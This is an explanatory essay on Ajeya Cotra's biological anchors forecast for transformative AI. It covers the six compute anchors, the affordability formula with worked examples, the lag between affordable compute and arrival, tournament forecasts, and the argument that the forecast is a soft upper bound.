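# What the biological anchors forecast estimates: affordable compute, an upper bound, or the arrival of transformative AI

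## What the biological anchors report calculates

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called the Bio Anchors report, is a draft forecast of when a developer could first afford the computing power to train an AI system that transforms the world economy. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI, and posted it online for comment. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media. The forecast still spread widely. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls it the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s, but finds its headline date no longer plausible.

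That date is a median close to 2050. Some readers take it as the year when enough computing power becomes affordable, others as a rough latest date for transformative AI, and others as a best guess at when transformative AI will arrive. Some critics hold that it carries no information about the arrival. Judging between these readings requires knowing which event the 50% refers to and which assumptions produce it.

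### Transformative AI and the compute to train it

Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) as software that changes the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Growth in world output rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850, and her definition requires the same tenfold acceleration from AI. The world economy now grows at 2 to 3% a year, so TAI would have to raise that to 20 to 30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

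Under the proviso about profitable use, whether software counts as TAI depends on what it could do for growth, so a government ban would not make it less transformative. Other forecasters use the same name for a different event. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that a survey at the end of a 2022 forecasting tournament counted TAI only if measured world output rose more than 15% above its previous peak within a year.

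TAI could take many forms. Cotra estimates the resources needed to train one of them, a single model general enough that many copies working across the economy would bring about the acceleration. She pictures something like a virtual human who does remote work about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She told Filan that she considers this sufficient for TAI, though a somewhat less capable model might also be enough.

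The report measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the final run that sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. It excludes the smaller experiments that precede that run. The most compute-intensive run of 2019, which produced DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million.

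### From six anchors to one distribution

No one can measure how much training compute TAI needs, so Cotra reasons from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. She starts from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP every second. The lifetime anchor multiplies that rate by the billion seconds between birth and about age 32, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP, and then raises the result about a thousandfold, largely because machine learning needs far more examples than people do. The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by all nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Three neural network anchors fall between those two. They assume a model that computes at ten times the brain's rate and has as many parameters as a network of that size normally has, and they use trends in machine learning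 to estimate how many training examples it needs. They differ in the effective horizon length, the time a model must act before feedback shows whether it did well: seconds or minutes for the short horizon, hours or days for the medium, and months or years for the long. The genome anchor keeps a long horizon but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Each anchor gives a wide probability distribution over the compute required, and Cotra averages the six, weighting each by her probability that the smallest training run that would work falls where that anchor puts it.

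| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Requirement halves every | Median requirement by 2100 (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 10²⁶ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10³¹ | 3 years | 3 × 10²⁹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 × 10³⁰ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 × 10³¹ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10³⁴ | 15% |
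| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 10³⁶ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | higher still | – | – | 10% |

The neural network anchors differ mostly because of their horizons, since each data point takes more computation when the horizon is longer. A language model gets feedback after each word it predicts, while a model that plays ten-minute games of StarCraft and learns only whether it won gets one data point per game. Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

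Cotra also adjusted the distributions to account for TAI not having been built by 2020. If a training run the size of AlphaStar's were enough for TAI, some company would probably have built it already. So she set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to about zero and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher values. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability this way, and its median moved from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The weights are judgements, and Cotra called them the most subjective part of the exercise when Filan asked about them. The blended distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

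The last row of the table covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra gave this a 10% probability. Her main reason for not going much higher is that machine learning has already matched some products of evolution with a tiny fraction of the computation. By her estimates, the whole AlphaStar run used less computation than our ancestors' nervous systems performed in one second. She thought 25% was defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. The framework gives no estimate of how much compute TAI would need if the evolution anchor is too low, so she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century in that case, which she called a somewhat conservative assumption.

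### Three trends and one comparison

The distribution covers the compute that TAI would require in 2020. To estimate dates, Cotra compares the requirement in each later year with the most compute that any one project could and would buy. One trend lowers the requirement, and two others raise that maximum.

Algorithmic progress lowers the requirement, since better methods reach the same performance with fewer FLOP. Cotra's main evidence was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She expected slower gains for TAI, because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark but can't yet do that for a transformative model. Her halving times run from 2 to 3.5 years. She gave slower rates and smaller total gains to the anchors with lower compute requirements, reasoning that they leave less waste to remove.

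Cheaper hardware makes more compute affordable. Cotra assumes that the price of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years. According to Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to the model, she assumes the improvement levels off after about six orders of magnitude. She trusted this forecast until about 2040 and much less after that.

Rising spending also increases the amount of compute available for training. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040. She based the 2040 figure on the finances of large technology companies, which each held $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash and might borrow against market values near $1 trillion. She divided the resulting budget between the final run and the project's other costs. For the longer term, she capped the cost of a single run at 1% of the largest national economy's GDP,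 citing the Manhattan and Apollo projects as precedents.

Cotra spent far less time on these trends than on the 2020 distribution, so *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* treats disagreement about them as unsurprising.

With R(y) for the compute required in year y and A(y) for the compute affordable in that year, the output is

F(y) = P(R(y) ≤ A(y)).

F(y) is the probability that by year y some project could pay for the final training run of a transformative model. The formula leaves out whether that project would also have the data, training environments and know-how.

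The requirement, R(y), is a probability distribution, while A(y) is a single number for each year, calculated from assumed paths of prices and spending. All the uncertainty in F therefore comes from R(y). Doubt about future chip prices or budgets does not widen the curve, and testing other assumptions about them requires running the model again with different inputs. Cotra supplied a conservative and an aggressive version alongside her best guess.

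### A crossing worked through

For example, the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, has a median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020. The requirement halves every 2 years, so by 2040 it has fallen by a factor of about a thousand, to its floor of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, a figure she called optimistic for that year. In the forecast, the price halves twice by 2025, so a dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and a $1 billion project can buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After 2025, the price keeps halving every 2.5 years and spending doubles every 2.5 years, so affordable compute quadruples over the same period. Hadshar found the 2.5-year doubling time for spending in the model, although Cotra's text gives about two years.

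| Year | Required (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Spending on one run | Affordable (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 9 × 10³² | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $4 billion | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | 1.7 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $16 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $64 billion | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | 3 × 10³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $256 billion | 2.6 × 10³¹ |
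| 2046 | 3 × 10³¹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | $338 billion | 4.6 × 10³¹ |

The lines cross in 2045, or in 2044 if spending is instead $100 billion in 2040 and doubles every two years from there. The spending cap does not yet apply. If the American economy grows by 3% a year from about $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of output will be about $440 billion in 2045.

In 2025 the required compute is about 13 million times the affordable amount. Better algorithms narrow that gap by a factor of about 180, and cheaper hardware and larger budgets each narrow it by a further factor of about 260.

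In 2045, affordable compute reaches the median of the medium-horizon anchor's distribution. If that anchor is right, there is then an even chance that affordable compute meets the requirement. The anchor has a weight of 30%, so it adds 15 percentage points to F. Each of the other anchors adds its own weight multiplied by the share of its distribution that lies below the affordable level. This arithmetic is simpler than the model, whose trends bend gradually towards their limits, so the model's curve rises more slowly than this one.

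### What "2020 techniques" and "affordable" mean

Cotra's starting distribution assumes the architectures and algorithms of 2020, but the forecast as a whole allows methods to improve. Even the 2020 figure gives researchers a few years to design the training run, and after that the requirement falls according to the schedule in the first table. If methods were truly frozen, the medium-horizon requirement would stay at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. With the same prices and budgets, and with the spending cap now in force, affordable compute would not reach that level until about 2066, some two decades later than in the worked example.

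The schedule covers steady, incremental gains within each anchor, but the weights on the anchors do not change. Cotra considered the fixed weights a shortcoming because she expected researchers to learn how to train long-horizon skills with short-horizon feedback, for instance by having people reward promising intermediate steps. She thought this was more likely to work in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and wrote that a more accurate model would make shorter horizons more probable over time.

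The report also uses "affordable" to cover willingness as well as ability to pay. Cotra's budget estimates for 2040 assume that companies have already worked up to billion-dollar training runs and are motivated by the prospect of a transformative model. If investors doubted that such a run would succeed, A(y) would be lower, even with the same chips at the same prices.

The forecast depends heavily on how fast spending grows. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, tested the model with forecasts from its superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. Their answers implied that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years. Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution of requirements and replaced her trends with the superforecasters'. The chance of affordable compute by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the median moved to around 2090. Slower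 growth in spending was the biggest single cause. In the worked example, that change alone moves the crossing from 2045 to about 2056.

### The headline figures and the ceiling on the curve

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, F reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and almost 80% in 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Epoch AI gives the 2100 figure as about 78%.

The 50% point is the median, the year by which the forecast gives an even chance. It is probably not the most likely single year. F rises from about 8% in 2030 to about 46% in 2050, nearly two percentage points a year. Over the next 50 years it rises about 32 points, less than two-thirds of a point a year. The probability per year is highest in the two decades before the median, while budgets are still growing fast and algorithms still have room to improve.

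The curve does not have to reach 100%. F(y) is the sum of six terms, one for each anchor, and each term is the anchor's weight multiplied by the chance that its requirement has come within reach by year y. The six weights add up to 90%, and the reserve contributes nothing in any year the model covers, so even unlimited computing power would leave F at 90%. In 2100, F is about 12 points below that because some of the requirements the anchors allow for are still out of reach. By then a dollar buys about 10²³ FLOP and the spending cap permits a run of roughly $2.2 trillion, which gives about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, while the median requirement on the evolution anchor is still 10³⁶ FLOP.

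The forecast has no average date because part of its probability is not assigned to any date. It still has a median, but the median depends on the size of the reserve. If a reader raises the reserve to the 25% that Cotra thought defensible and shrinks the weights on the six anchors in proportion, F in 2100 drops from 78% to 65%. The median moves from 2052 to the later year when the original curve passes 60%, even though the assumptions about chips, budgets and algorithms are unchanged.

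## The reading as a statement about computing power alone

On the most literal reading, 2052 is the year by which there is an even chance that some project could pay for the final training run of a transformative model. The report's wording supports this. In a passage quoted in Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Cotra writes that the model estimates the probability that some AI project could obtain the compute to train a transformative model with contemporary methods, if algorithms, spending and compute prices follow a "business-as-usual" course. She says it is "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI". Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected advanced AI sooner and rejected the whole method.

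"Business as usual" excludes events that would slow the trends or speed them up. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that the report did not try to model "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". A war or a global ban would presumably count. In the update, Cotra wrote that she had extended trend lines for algorithms, hardware and spending without asking how much extra investment profitable AI would attract, or how much of the research AI would come to do. The effect could be large. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of automation, as summarised in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), reaches full automation around 2040 on its default settings, but in 2053 if partial automation does not speed up progress.

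### Two dates and the lag between them

Let A, written without a year in brackets, be the affordability date, the first year in which affordable compute reaches required compute. F(y) is then the probability that A falls in or before year y. Let T be the arrival date, the year in which someone actually develops TAI. The lag is the difference:

L = T − A.

If L is always zero, F(y) is also the probability of arrival by year y. Cotra told Filan that she used affordability as a "proxy" for the arrival of TAI because it was concrete enough to have a median. TAI might arrive sooner, by a cheaper route that makes L negative, or later, if data and training environments were not ready. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecast of the same type, distinguishes even less between the two dates. Epoch AI describes its output both as the probability that compute needs have been met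 and as a forecast of when developers will deploy TAI.

People who accepted Cotra's calculation could still disagree widely about T. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky put his median for TAI at 40 years away and said he knew several people whose medians were 15 years or less, based on their own interpretations of the same report. He described the report as a tool that each reader has to combine with other evidence to make such forecasts.

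The model does make one assumption about the lag. Cotra told Filan that the analysis assumes some amount of compute, within the biological range, would let today's researchers work out how to train a transformative model "within a few years". If someone gives that premise a 10% chance, she said, the model would cap their probability of TAI this century at 10%. On that premise, she expected the remaining work to take a few years once the compute was available. But researchers who see the crossing coming can collect data and test designs on smaller models beforehand, in which case L might be close to zero. If they misjudge how much compute is required, they may start too late.

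### What the lag contains

Data are probably the largest item. A model learns by attempting a task a huge number of times and getting feedback, so its developer needs many recorded examples or a training environment, such as a game or simulated workplace, that scores the model's attempts. Cotra acknowledged in the report that a fully precise estimate would lower F somewhat, because suitable datasets and environments might be missing when the compute became available.

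Research takes time as well. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell* (2021), a summary for general readers, lists hiring researchers and running experiments among the things a developer needs besides computing power. Many experiments fail, and a failure at large scale can delay the work by months. Cotra budgets money for this research, but the model has no term for how long it takes.

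The final training run could also be slow. Filan gave the example of a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on computers that perform 10²⁰ FLOP a second, which would take 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. Cotra replied that developers can do most of the work in parallel. A model that needs 100 million data points can often process 100,000 at once, leaving only 1,000 sequential steps. A developer with enough chips can then finish much sooner for a similar number of FLOP. She was less sure that this would work for the long-horizon and evolution anchors. If each data point covers a month of activity, 1,000 sequential steps last about 83 years unless the model acts faster than a person. Cotra thought that including this delay might extend the late end of her forecast, but she did not pursue it because she cared most about the early end.

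A developer must also decide to pay for the run. Affordable compute already includes willingness to spend, so doubts about success delay A if they shrink the budget, and lengthen L if they hold up a run that a company could already finance. Cotra told Filan that people are quite risk averse with sums this large. To improve her estimate, she would have worked out how much of the profit a firm could keep and how much lenders would advance. Spending matters most in the early years. If developers had been willing at the start to spend $100 billion on a run instead of $1 billion, her probability for the following five years would have been 10% instead of 3%.

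Cotra named robustness testing and regulatory compliance as possible bottlenecks that can add further delay. Governments could also prevent the training run. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argued that governments could easily control chip factories, which cost billions and are hard to hide, and that they already restrict nuclear power and human cloning. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no regulation would look bad in hindsight. A second commenter expected governments to act too late and thought they would want powerful AI for themselves.

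Matthew Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's framework, tried to quantify such delays. In May 2023 he thought TAI would probably arrive within 15 years if there were no substantial regulation, major war or other large disruption. His median was about 20 years after he allowed for delays and for the chance that his model was wrong. A reader of the forum version of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* objected that the effect of regulation varies so much that a delay near zero remains a serious possibility. The distribution of L may therefore have much of its probability near zero and still have a long tail.

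Developers can also choose to delay a training run that they could afford. Barnett left coordinated delays of this kind out of his 15-year estimate, along with regulation and war. A pause by one company would not necessarily change T, because a rival could train a transformative model first.

Economic adoption mostly falls outside the lag. Cotra's definition depends on what software could do for growth, so T is the year when the software exists, however slowly firms adopt it. This excludes what might otherwise be one of the longest delays. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs, and suggests about 10 years for AI. Adoption that slow would delay faster growth, but not necessarily T.

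The separation is incomplete, because slow adoption can delay A itself by reducing the income that pays for larger training runs. Copies of a model also need chips to run on. Barnett estimated that all the AI hardware in the world in 2023 could have run only about 10 million human-equivalent workers, even with software as efficient as the brain. The human labour force is around 3 billion. Cotra's definition doesn't settle whether a model counts as transformative while the chips to run it are that scarce.

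### How far a lag moves the median

Suppose first that the lag is the same whenever the compute becomes affordable. The arrival curve is then the affordability curve shifted to the right:

P(T ≤ y) = F(y − L).

The median moves by exactly L years. The probability for a given year falls more if the curve is steeper just before that year. The table below uses four values of F (8% in 2030, about 20% in 2036, 46% in 2050 and 50% in 2052) and linear interpolation between them.

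| Lag | Median arrival date | Chance of arrival by 2036 | Chance of arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2052 | 20% | 46% |
| 2 years | 2054 | 16% | 42% |
| 5 years | 2057 | 10% | 37% |
| 15 years | 2067 | under 3% | 18% |

A five-year lag modestly lowers the chance of arrival by 2050 but halves the chance by 2036. The earlier date mattered more to Open Philanthropy. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy's most important question was whether there was a convincing case for a chance of "tens of percent" within 10 to 20 years. Since 2016 it had used a probability of at least 10% by 2036. With a five-year lag, the chance by 2036 stays just high enough to support that figure, but with a 15-year lag it falls below 10%.

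The calculation changes if the lag is uncertain. Suppose lags of 2, 5 and 15 years each have a one-third chance, whatever the value of A, and F reaches 60% in 2064, the year Cotra gave in 2020 for her own 60% point. The average lag is a little over seven years, but the median arrival date moves almost ten years later, to about 2062. By that year the chance of arrival is 57% with the two-year lag, 54% with the five-year lag and 40% with the 15-year lag. F rises faster before 2052 than after it, so compared with a fixed lag of average length, the 15-year lag lowers the chance of arrival by more than the two shorter lags together raise it. Adding the average lag to Cotra's median therefore gives too early a date in this example.

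Even so, most of the uncertainty about arrival comes from A. Cotra's probabilities rise from 10% to 60% over about 32 years. She told Filan that factors outside the model added considerable uncertainty, but less than the 22 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the compute requirement.

### Too high in 2025, too low in 2075

The lag probably depends on when compute becomes affordable. If it had become affordable by 2025, developers would have had only a few years to build what they needed, such as datasets and testing procedures. Cotra expected her model to overestimate the probability of TAI for dates that close, according to a passage quoted in Karnofsky's reply. For dates as distant as 2075, she expected an underestimate, because by then people would probably have found an entirely different path to TAI. According to Karnofsky's summary, she considered the forecast most useful for the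 years in between.

These errors could differ greatly in size. In 2021 the model's probability of affordable compute within five years was about 3%, so it could have been too high by at most three percentage points. Its probability by 2075 is roughly two-thirds, so it could be too low by up to about 33 percentage points. Cotra did not name the year in which the estimates switch from too high to too low. The median of 2052 is too early as an arrival date if that year comes later, and too late if it comes earlier. She nonetheless treated the median as a rough central estimate.

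The model includes a small allowance for later discoveries. Cotra told Filan that the probability reserved for requirements beyond all six anchors falls from 10% in 2020 to 3% by 2100, and that the difference is divided among the anchors. The ceiling on F therefore rises from 90% to 97% over that period. If the reserve stayed at 10%, F would reach about 70% in 2100 instead of almost 80%. The falling reserve has little effect in the early years, when missing data and environments are most likely to cause delay.

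### Whether money can buy data and environments

If developers can buy data as readily as chips, the lag may be short. In a long argument in the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, greghb, who had worked on benchmarks for language systems, thought that Cotra had neglected data as a bottleneck that might be as important as compute. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned by predicting the next word, a task for which a vast supply of text already existed. If text carried too weak a signal, developers would have more compute but no obvious way to use it. Estimating the arrival date would then require estimating what data could produce general intelligence, and greghb doubted that anyone knew.

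Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied that a company spending $10 billion on compute for one run could spend a tenth as much on data, enough to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build training environments and prepare examples. He added that the approach had to work for only one transformative or dangerous task. He also thought that Cotra's 10% reserve already covered the risk of a data shortage, and he attributed about half of the reserve to that risk.

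In response, greghb questioned what the money would buy. People can produce translated sentences and captioned videos to order, but these are familiar examples because they are easy to produce. For general abilities, researchers lacked a good measure of success, and without one they could not train a model to improve. Kokotajlo had suggested that success at predicting text was itself a good measure, but greghb answered that the evidence that it tracked human judgements of language ability came from two small experiments, one with 8 data points and the other with 24. Physics textbooks offered a harder test. Many of them print the answers to exercises at the back, so a model that predicted those answers would have to learn some physics. But greghb was unsure whether existing text contained enough information for that, or whether researchers would be able to tell.

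Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most of these particulars. He was not persuaded that one task out of many would be enough, because if five or more independent tasks could each transform the world, transformative events should have been more common in history. But he kept his confidence in Cotra's overall numbers. Once compute is plentiful and data are scarce, he expected money and talent to move to data, with several decades to solve the problem. Developers could use the growing internet, record the work of researchers and contractors, and design products that collect data. Science and engineering seemed especially suitable because much of the work leaves digital records. AI systems might also learn by competing with each other, which would take a lot of compute but less human data. He still considered the shortage of data and environments one of the strongest objections to the report, stronger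 than the points Yudkowsky had emphasised.

Training on text has taken models further than greghb feared it would. By 2023, as Barnett noted, OpenAI's GPT-4 was achieving leading results on a wide variety of tasks with minimal task-specific training. Later models have gone far beyond textbook physics. Barnett also argued that data should be less of a constraint than compute. When a developer divides compute efficiently between a larger model and more examples, data grows only with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times the data. He cited an estimate that low-quality internet text could support the existing trend until at least 2030, and possibly until 2050.

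The supply of data may still fall short of what Cotra's figures require. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* compared an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text with the report's median requirement of 22 trillion data points, which is about seven times as many. Audio, video, private messages and human feedback might fill the gap, and a developer can also use less data by using more compute.

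Developers can't easily fix a shortage of tasks they can score by collecting more text. It seems easiest for them to buy useful practice for a model when they can check the results. Barnett expected no general shortage of data, but thought that particular tasks might lack enough high-quality examples. Robotics might be one of them, because skills learned in simulation may transfer poorly to the physical world. He thought such bottlenecks could delay AI's effects, but found a delay of 30 years or more less plausible after the progress in language models.

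This matters less if TAI can begin with a narrower set of skills. In her 2022 update, Cotra no longer thought the first transformative model had to do almost everything a remote worker can do. Automating most AI research and engineering might be enough, since the resulting systems could speed up everything that followed. Developers have comparatively plentiful data for that work, including public code, their companies' internal code and keystroke records from software engineers. She also thought code preserves most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that produced it.

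### What forecasters said about both dates

Another way to study the lag is to ask the same people about affordable compute and about arrival. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, came close to doing so. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects made forecasts and exchanged arguments in teams. Hadshar inferred inputs for Cotra's model from three of the questions, which covered the price of computing hardware, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training on a standard image-classification test. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions.

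The superforecasters expected less compute to be available than Cotra did. They expected hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5, and the largest experiment by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had expected $1 billion for 2025. They were more optimistic about algorithms, expecting compute requirements to halve every 1.6 years, but that forecast covered only image classification, which Cotra expected to improve faster than training for TAI. With their forecasts and Cotra's distribution of requirements, the model gave about a 35% chance of affordable compute by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

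The forecasters' own dates for TAI were much later. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave TAI a 3.75% chance by 2070, roughly a ninth of the model's figure. The median was 13% for artificial general intelligence, the survey's term for cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or bring about a comparably profound transformation.

The lag alone is unlikely to explain these differences. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about 3% by 2030 and 20% by 2050. Under linear interpolation between the published values, the probability reaches 3.75% in about 2031 and 13% in about 2042. If the superforecasters accepted the whole calculation and only added a fixed lag, it would have to be about 39 years for TAI and 28 years for artificial general intelligence. Delays that long would require something like a lasting ban, or a data problem that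 decades of spending failed to solve.

Disagreement about the requirement itself is a more likely cause. The tournament had no question about how much compute TAI would need, and Hadshar thought it unlikely that the forecasters would accept Cotra's assumptions. The survey's definition of TAI also differed from Cotra's. It required measured growth of more than 15% in a year, so slow adoption could delay TAI long after the software existed. A forecaster might also expect very capable AI but doubt that it would raise growth so much. The difference between 13% and 3.75% suggests that the growth requirement mattered, although artificial general intelligence also differs from Cotra's TAI.

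The answers were also inconsistent. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070 but only a 3% chance that growth would pass 15%, the threshold that defined TAI, by 2100. The gap was wider among experts, who gave 16% for TAI by 2070 and 10% for the growth threshold by 2100. The spending forecasts were not a reliable guide to affordability either, because by 2023 the estimated cost of the largest run had already passed the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024. Measuring the lag would require asking each forecaster how much compute TAI needs, when a project could afford it, and when TAI as Cotra defined it would arrive.

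## The reading as a soft upper bound

Cotra estimated the cost of the "big model path", which is to train one very large model with methods like those of 2020, improved at the usual rate. TAI might arrive by a cheaper route. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she argues that once the big model path is affordable, someone will plausibly develop TAI "through that route or any cheaper route". If she is right, a median of 2052 for when the path becomes affordable implies a median of about 2052 or earlier for TAI.

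### The cheaper-route argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The big model path would work. Some amount of compute within the range of the anchors would produce a transformative model.
2. Once a project can afford that path, someone takes it, after a lag for data, research and the decision to pay.
3. If a cheaper route opens earlier, someone takes it sooner, and attempts at other routes do not hold up the big model path.
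4. So TAI arrives no later than the affordability date of the big model path plus the lag.

To derive the conclusion, let Aᵢ be the year in which route i becomes affordable, and Lᵢ the lag between that year and a finished system. A route that never works has an infinite Aᵢ. TAI arrives by whichever route finishes first:

T = minᵢ (Aᵢ + Lᵢ).

The big model path is one of these routes, so T can't be later than A_big + L_big. If the big model path would finish by year y, TAI arrives by year y, either on that path or on a faster one. Arrival by year y is therefore at least as probable as the big model path finishing by then:

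P(T ≤ y) ≥ P(A_big + L_big ≤ y).

With no lag, the right-hand side is F(y), the model's output. F reaches 50% in 2052, so the median arrival year for TAI is 2052 or earlier. A fixed lag of five years moves this limit to 2057.

We can't calculate how much earlier the true median is from the inequality alone, because that depends on the other routes. Suppose their combined chance of success rises evenly from zero in 2020 to 30% in 2052, and that they succeed or fail independently of the big model path. Interpolating between the same values of F as before gives a median for T of about 2044. If the big model path also has a five-year lag, the median is about 2048, so in this example the cheaper routes more than offset the lag. They would help less if the same obstacle, such as missing training data, blocked every route.

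Cotra accepted the argument that transformative AI could arrive by a cheaper route. She wrote that if her analysis was right about when the big model path would be attainable, her probabilities should be too low. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were fairly confident that they were too low. These advisers gave more weight than she did to the anchors that required less compute, and they found the cheaper-route argument more convincing. Cotra thought the overall direction of the error was unclear because of other distortions, many of which made her probabilities too high.

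### Where the bound is soft

The bound is soft because it depends on premises that are plausible but unproved. The most important is that the big model path works, which Yudkowsky thought was probably false. Karnofsky did not expect the exact architecture of the GPT models to produce TAI, but he thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve the methods and build training environments.

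Cotra's 10% reserve accounts for some of this doubt, but more doubt would weaken the bound. If a reader gives a 60% chance, instead of Cotra's 90%, that some training run within the anchors' range would work, and keeps the anchors' relative weights, the minimum chance of TAI by 2052 drops from 50% to 33%. The latest date for the median moves from 2052 to about 2094.

Doubts about data, testing and regulation weaken the premise that someone takes the path once it is affordable. If those doubts are right, L_big is longer and the bound moves later. A war or a chip shortage would delay A_big. A lasting worldwide ban could delay every route at once, including the cheaper ones.

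The premise about cheaper routes can fail if the routes interfere with each other. A promising approach might absorb money and talent for years before failing, or an accident with a less capable system might lead governments to restrict large training runs. Either would make the big model path finish later than Cotra's trends imply. But success on a partial route could also speed up the big model path by bringing in revenue and automating some of the research.

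Cotra's figures already include some of the cheaper routes. She wrote that for each anchor she assumed, besides the path she described, a broad range of "unknown unknown" paths of similar difficulty. In the report, she counts an anchor as correct if any successful run uses about as much compute as it predicts, whatever the model's design. F(y) is therefore closer to the probability for a family of routes than to the probability for the big model path alone. The inequality still holds for a family, but fewer routes remain outside the family that could bring the date forward.

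### Compute, dates and credences

People use "bound" for limits on three different quantities in this debate: the compute that TAI requires, the date of its arrival, and the probability that a reasonable person could assign to it.

A bound on compute says how many FLOP TAI needs at most. To turn it into a bound on the date, one must add forecasts of algorithms, chip prices and budgets. In Cotra's model, for example, the evolution anchor's median requirement in 2100 is still about five times the compute a project could afford. So someone could be sure that this much compute would be enough and still have no reason to expect TAI this century.

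A bound on the date usually applies to one point of a distribution. If 2052 is an upper bound on the median, TAI has at least an even chance of arriving by then, but it could still arrive later even if all the premises are true.

Cotra set a lower bound on credences when she weighted the anchors. She gave about an 80% probability that the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less compute, would work. She could see how someone might choose a figure closer to one-third, but not how anyone would choose one much lower. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* applied the same approach to the arrival of TAI.

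### Karnofsky's ranges

Karnofsky wrote the essay for sceptics, and he accepted most of the weaknesses they had pointed out. He thought it unlikely that a developer would create TAI in a single enormous run of trial and error. He expected narrow systems to become useful first and attract money, data and attention. Developers would then make them steadily broader, until some combination of them could automate enough scientific and technological work to be transformative.

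He contrasted the biological anchors method with climate models, which, as he understood them, are meant to include every major influence on temperature and combine the best estimates. Cotra's model leaves out factors that can already be identified and will almost certainly matter. He therefore used it, together with informal reasoning about those factors, to decide which probabilities he could take seriously rather than to find the most likely year.

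| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

His case for 2060 was that developers would be "swimming in compute" by then. The trends in the worked example support this. In 2060 a project could spend about $690 billion on a run and buy around 4.5 × 10³³ FLOP. That is 150 times the median requirement on the medium-horizon anchor and nearly half the median requirement on the long-horizon anchor. Developers would also have had 40 years to find better algorithms, collect data and remove other obstacles. By 2100 they would have had 80 years, longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he wrote.

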